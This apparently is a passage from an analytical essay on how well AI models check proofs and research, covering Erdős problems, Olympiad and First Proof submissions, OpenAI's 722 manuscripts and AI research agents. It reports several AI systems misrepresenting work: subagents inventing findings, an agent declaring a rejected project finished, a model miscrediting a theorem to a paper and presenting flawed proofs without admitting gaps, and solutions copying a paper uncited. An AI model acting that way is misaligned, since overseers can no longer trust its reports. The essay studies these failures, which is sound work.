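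The self-knowledge reading only requires a model's estimates to be accurate, wherever they come from, so it is compatible with weak privileged access. But if privileged access is weak, a developer who wants to predict a model's errors may do just as well by training a different model on the first model's successes and failures.

### Which reading is nearer

The evidence is stronger for the self-knowledge reading than for the grading reading, because Cash and colleagues tested it directly by having people and models answer the same questions and estimate their own scores. The closest equivalent for the grading reading is OpenAI's test of code critics, but those critics were specially trained and reviewed another model's work. Claude Sonnet's results show that the self-knowledge reading can hold for one model on short quizzes, when compared with crowdworkers who were close to guessing. They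 don't show that it holds for models in general, or for the longer tasks on which agents are overconfident.

A stronger test would have people and current models attempt the same long tasks and estimate how likely they were to have succeeded at each one. It would have to score discrimination as well as calibration, because a model could be well calibrated just by giving its usual success rate as the estimate for every task.

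## Records from real use

Researchers and companies already act on models' assessments of AI-written work, and experts have sometimes checked the same work afterwards. Most of these cases come from mathematics, where experts usually end up agreeing on whether a proof is correct. Nobody planted the errors in this work, and several of the models are stronger than most models in the experiments above.

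### A filter for the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried Google's model on 700 problems that the database listed as open. An AI verifier screened the candidate solutions, and human experts graded the ones that passed.

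| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidates that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Candidates that the experts could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem as intended | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

Of the 200 graded candidates, 137 were wrong, so the verifier's approval was a poor reason to believe a proof. The verifier may still have been useful, because most candidates were probably wrong before filtering, and even a fairly good filter lets through more wrong proofs than right ones when right ones are rare.

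The experts graded only the candidates the verifier had passed, so its false acceptance rate is uncertain, but it was at least about 22%. That minimum assumes all 488 rejected candidates were wrong proofs, which would mean the verifier passed 137 of 625 wrong proofs. If some of the 488 were right, or were admissions of failure instead of proofs, it passed a larger share. There is no similar minimum for the false rejection rate, because nobody knows how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

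The filter saved the experts time. They found one useful answer for every 16 candidates that passed. Without the filter, they would have had to read 700 candidates and, unless the verifier had rejected many good ones, would have found about one useful answer in every 54.

Fifty of the 63 technically correct proofs relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. Someone who knew why Erdős had asked the question could catch this mistake quickly.

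Experts also had to check whether the answers were new. Eight of the 13 useful results had earlier solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues at first mistakenly counted one of these as new and reclassified it within a week of posting the paper. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard.

A second case comes from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that took part officially and scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system submitted a proof only after a panel of AI verifiers had approved it. Official graders gave full marks to four of the six proofs and one point out of seven to each of the other two.

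The verifier that guided the search also gave credit to those two proofs, as did a separate jury of models that assessed them afterwards. This is what one would expect if different models accept the same false arguments. The two proofs were for problems 3 and 6, traditionally the hardest in the contest. Six proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern matches the earlier finding that overall accuracy can hide failures on hard items.

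### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians collect problems they have solved but not yet published and give them to AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which four systems attempted ten research problems. A technical fault kept one system from answering one problem, which left 39 submissions. Two or three experts from a pool of 30 refereed each submission without knowing which system had written it.

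Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the organisers paid the referees, who spent two days together at Harvard. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI proofs "a painful, thankless task". A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, with any error so easy to fix that the referee wouldn't have to see the correction.

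Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed. The table counts the editors' decisions.

| System | Main model | Passed | Failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 9 | about $1,014 |

The three academic systems are programs that call commercial models many times. Scientific American says such programs use other models to check the first one's work, give it feedback and prompt it to continue. It adds that products such as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro already do some of this internally. The comparison therefore gives a rough idea of what extra checking adds.

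Moonshot cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil, which also called Claude and Gemini, passed on two problems where ChatGPT failed. Without the technical fault, it probably would have passed on a seventh problem, which ChatGPT solved. The two passes where ChatGPT failed fit Han's advice to use checks from different families of models, but they could easily be luck, and the programs differ in other ways.

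Spending more on checks didn't reliably prevent bad answers. ProofCouncil spent $951 on a geometry problem without solving it. But its submission clearly said that the main result remained unproved, which is more useful to a mathematician than a false proof.

The published summaries of the 22 failed submissions mention such an admission in only six cases, and two of those were unclear. One of the two called itself partial at the start but mostly read like a complete solution. Four of the six came from Momus, whose developers report that timeouts corrupted some runs and that the surrounding software inserted disclaimers. Some of these admissions may therefore have been error messages rather than a model's judgement of its own proof.

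The summaries don't mention ChatGPT 5.5 Pro admitting a problem in any of its five failures. OpenAI's prompt had told the model "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which does little to encourage reporting a gap. The model may have had some sign that these proofs were weak, just as the models in Ackerman's Delegate Game may have had more information about their errors than their choices showed. Either way, someone using the proofs would have had no warning.

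Two of ChatGPT's failures needed very different kinds of checking. On the geometry problem, it quoted a theorem almost identical to what it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem isn't in that paper, so a patient rater could have become suspicious just by looking up the paper.

The other failure was in probability theory. ChatGPT needed a property to hold for every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only for "almost every" one, which allows exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. An average human rater would probably have accepted the proof, or rejected it for an unrelated reason.

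Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions repeatedly treated routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest ones. This will mislead a rater who takes detail as a sign of care. The programs' attempts to check references also often failed. Some solutions to one problem closely followed a published paper, down to the labels in its diagrams, without citing it as their source.

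Researchers have since used the referee reports to test judge models. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the proofs, 13 of them flawed, so a judge that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time.

### When a wrong proof costs points

The third round, in autumn 2026, gave systems a reason to judge their own proofs before submitting them. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores for each problem ran from −1 to 1, a submission counted as correct at 0.5 or above, and declining a problem scored zero.

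If a right proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. A system with a 70% chance of being right gains 0.4 points on average by submitting, and one with a 30% chance loses 0.4. Under this scheme, a system would lose points for failures it can't recognise, whereas in the second round a false proof counted no worse than admitting failure.

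One of the five systems, Siege, used this option to decline five of the ten problems. Siege is a set of instructions and tools for Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the five proofs it submitted counted as correct. ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and an open-weight system called Humanize none.

Siege's decision not to submit five of the ten problems is hard to evaluate. If its five unsubmitted attempts were all wrong, it caught five of its seven failures. If some were right, it lost points by withholding them. ProofCouncil failed on only one of the ten problems, so it must have solved at least four that Siege declined, but that doesn't show whether Siege could have solved them. To find out, referees would have to grade Siege's unsubmitted attempts, if it wrote any. Two of the five proofs it did submit still fell short, so declining problems didn't make the remaining proofs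 reliable.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians, which didn't endorse the findings.

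OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them, Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts.

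The 2.4% figure (17 of 722) covers only faults that somebody noticed and OpenAI acted on almost immediately, so it isn't an error rate. Refereeing such work normally takes months, and a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The manuscripts also aren't 722 separate tests, as the three withdrawals show. When papers build on one another, one mistake can invalidate several, and checking each paper while assuming the others are right will miss it.

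Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. OpenAI says its own audit found them, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says researchers identified errors in some of the papers. The reports don't say whether the audit was done by people, by the model that wrote the proofs or by a different model, which matters for the forecast. If the model found its own sign error, that would count in favour of self-checking, although it would have been better to find it before publication.

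OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs. It acknowledges that the proofs without Lean versions may contain errors. The reports don't count errors separately for the two groups, so they can't show how much more reliable the proofs with Lean versions are.

How Lean works explains some of the difference. Lean would reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, so the faulty argument can't have passed as the paper gave it. But a Lean proof may differ from the written one, so a correct Lean file can accompany a faulty explanation. Lean also allows a placeholder, called "sorry", for an unproved step, so a file that runs may be incomplete. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) mentions the absence of these placeholders when it describes LeanMarathon, a system that formalised seven theorems connected with four Erdős problems.

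A complete Lean proof may still prove the wrong statement, and this kind of mistake spoiled 50 of the Erdős proofs. Some of the 14 revisions corrected statements, hypotheses or citations, and Lean wouldn't have caught all of those errors.

Formal checking is becoming practical for long proofs. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. If those figures are typical, a formal check adds about a fifth to the time. Other problems may be much harder to formalise, because Lean's library covers some branches of mathematics better than others.

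When a result has no formal proof, people have started asking other models to check it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* relays an account by Melissa Lee, who gave one of OpenAI's headline results to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model labeled it a serious hallucination and advised against citing it without a full expert audit. That verdict may be correct, or the model may reject any claim to have solved a famous problem. Until experts settle whether the proof is right, we can't use the verdict to judge either model's accuracy.

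Human readers also had trouble. One of Lee's senior colleagues couldn't follow a paper on a problem he had long found interesting, and said that as a referee he would have rejected it at once. That is a reasonable decision for a journal, but it doesn't settle whether the theorem is true. If the proof is correct, a study that used his rejection as the reference answer would penalise a model for accepting it.

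### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

AI research has no equivalent of Lean, because nothing can formally prove that an experiment was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is being used on data unlike its training data.

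Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use. They could send drafts to a subagent, a separate session that was given only the finished paper and a review form from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

The human authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The subagents had never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, so they were right about both papers, but they mostly chose "Weak Reject" where the authors saw no hope of acceptance. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

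The AI reviewers' written criticisms were better than their scores. One human reviewer complained that the agent seemed to have "hand-picked" the personality traits it studied, and the agent's own reviewer had used the same word. But the AI reviews listed such fundamental faults alongside many small ones, without making clear which were serious enough to reject the paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

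The self-check gave the right warning, but the agent carried on anyway, which is a different failure from approving bad work. A developer might improve such a system more by changing what happens after a rejection than by improving the reviewer.

The agents did better at checking individual results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented findings, and the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. In the study of tabular data, a new experiment seemed to reverse the main conclusion until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The agents could check these results against data or files, whereas deciding whether a paper deserves publication takes judgement. The count would not include any false result that both the agent and the research team missed.

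A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced another weak paper, and a separate session of the same model kept rejecting the drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues say they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An obvious next test would be to give the same AI reviewer the authors' own papers without saying who wrote them. Until someone does this, the false rejection rate is unknown. The evidence on false acceptance comes from two projects.

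The authors may also have been too harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The core research team openly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the weaknesses were so plain that other reviewers would probably have reached the same decision. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been grounds for rejecting them without a review.

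### Selection and missing comparisons

Which cases become public depends on who chooses them. In August 2026, before the large release, OpenAI published ten mathematical results and called them "a selection" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) notes that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the ten successes came from twenty attempts or a thousand.

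OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it gave the number of problems it had tried, roughly 4,000. The most important figure for the forecast, though, is how many of those the model marked as solved. If it marked 3,000 and OpenAI then discarded most of them, the model was bad at checking its work, and something else determined which solutions were published. The model was good at checking if it marked only slightly more than OpenAI published and the published proofs hold up. The published manuscripts don't show which of these happened.

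First Proof's second round has the opposite bias. The organisers first tried each problem on several leading models, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems used. The pass rate of 17 out of 39 is therefore a poor guide to ordinary mathematical work, where both answering and checking should be easier.

Developers also use models to measure their own progress. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended programming sessions as evidence that AI is helping to build AI. A language model judged those sessions, so the rate could rise without any improvement in the work. Suppose 60% of sessions succeed both this year and next, and the judge passes 90% of the successes each year. If it also passes 30% of the failures this year and 50% next year, because failures have become harder to spot, the measured success rate rises from 66%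 to 74%. A developer can rule this out by having people label a fresh sample each time.

These cases mostly lack error rates for people. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. The reviewers were researchers in the field, so the average rater in the forecast would presumably be less consistent. The experiments measured consistency and can't show which committee was right.

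Nobody had crowdworkers or trained non-experts judge the Erdős proofs, the Olympiad proofs or the First Proof submissions. For most of this material, their judgments would have been of little use. OpenAI wrote of the project's first round, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A model that accepted a third of the wrong proofs might easily judge them better than people who can't read them, but mathematicians would still have to check every proof it accepted.
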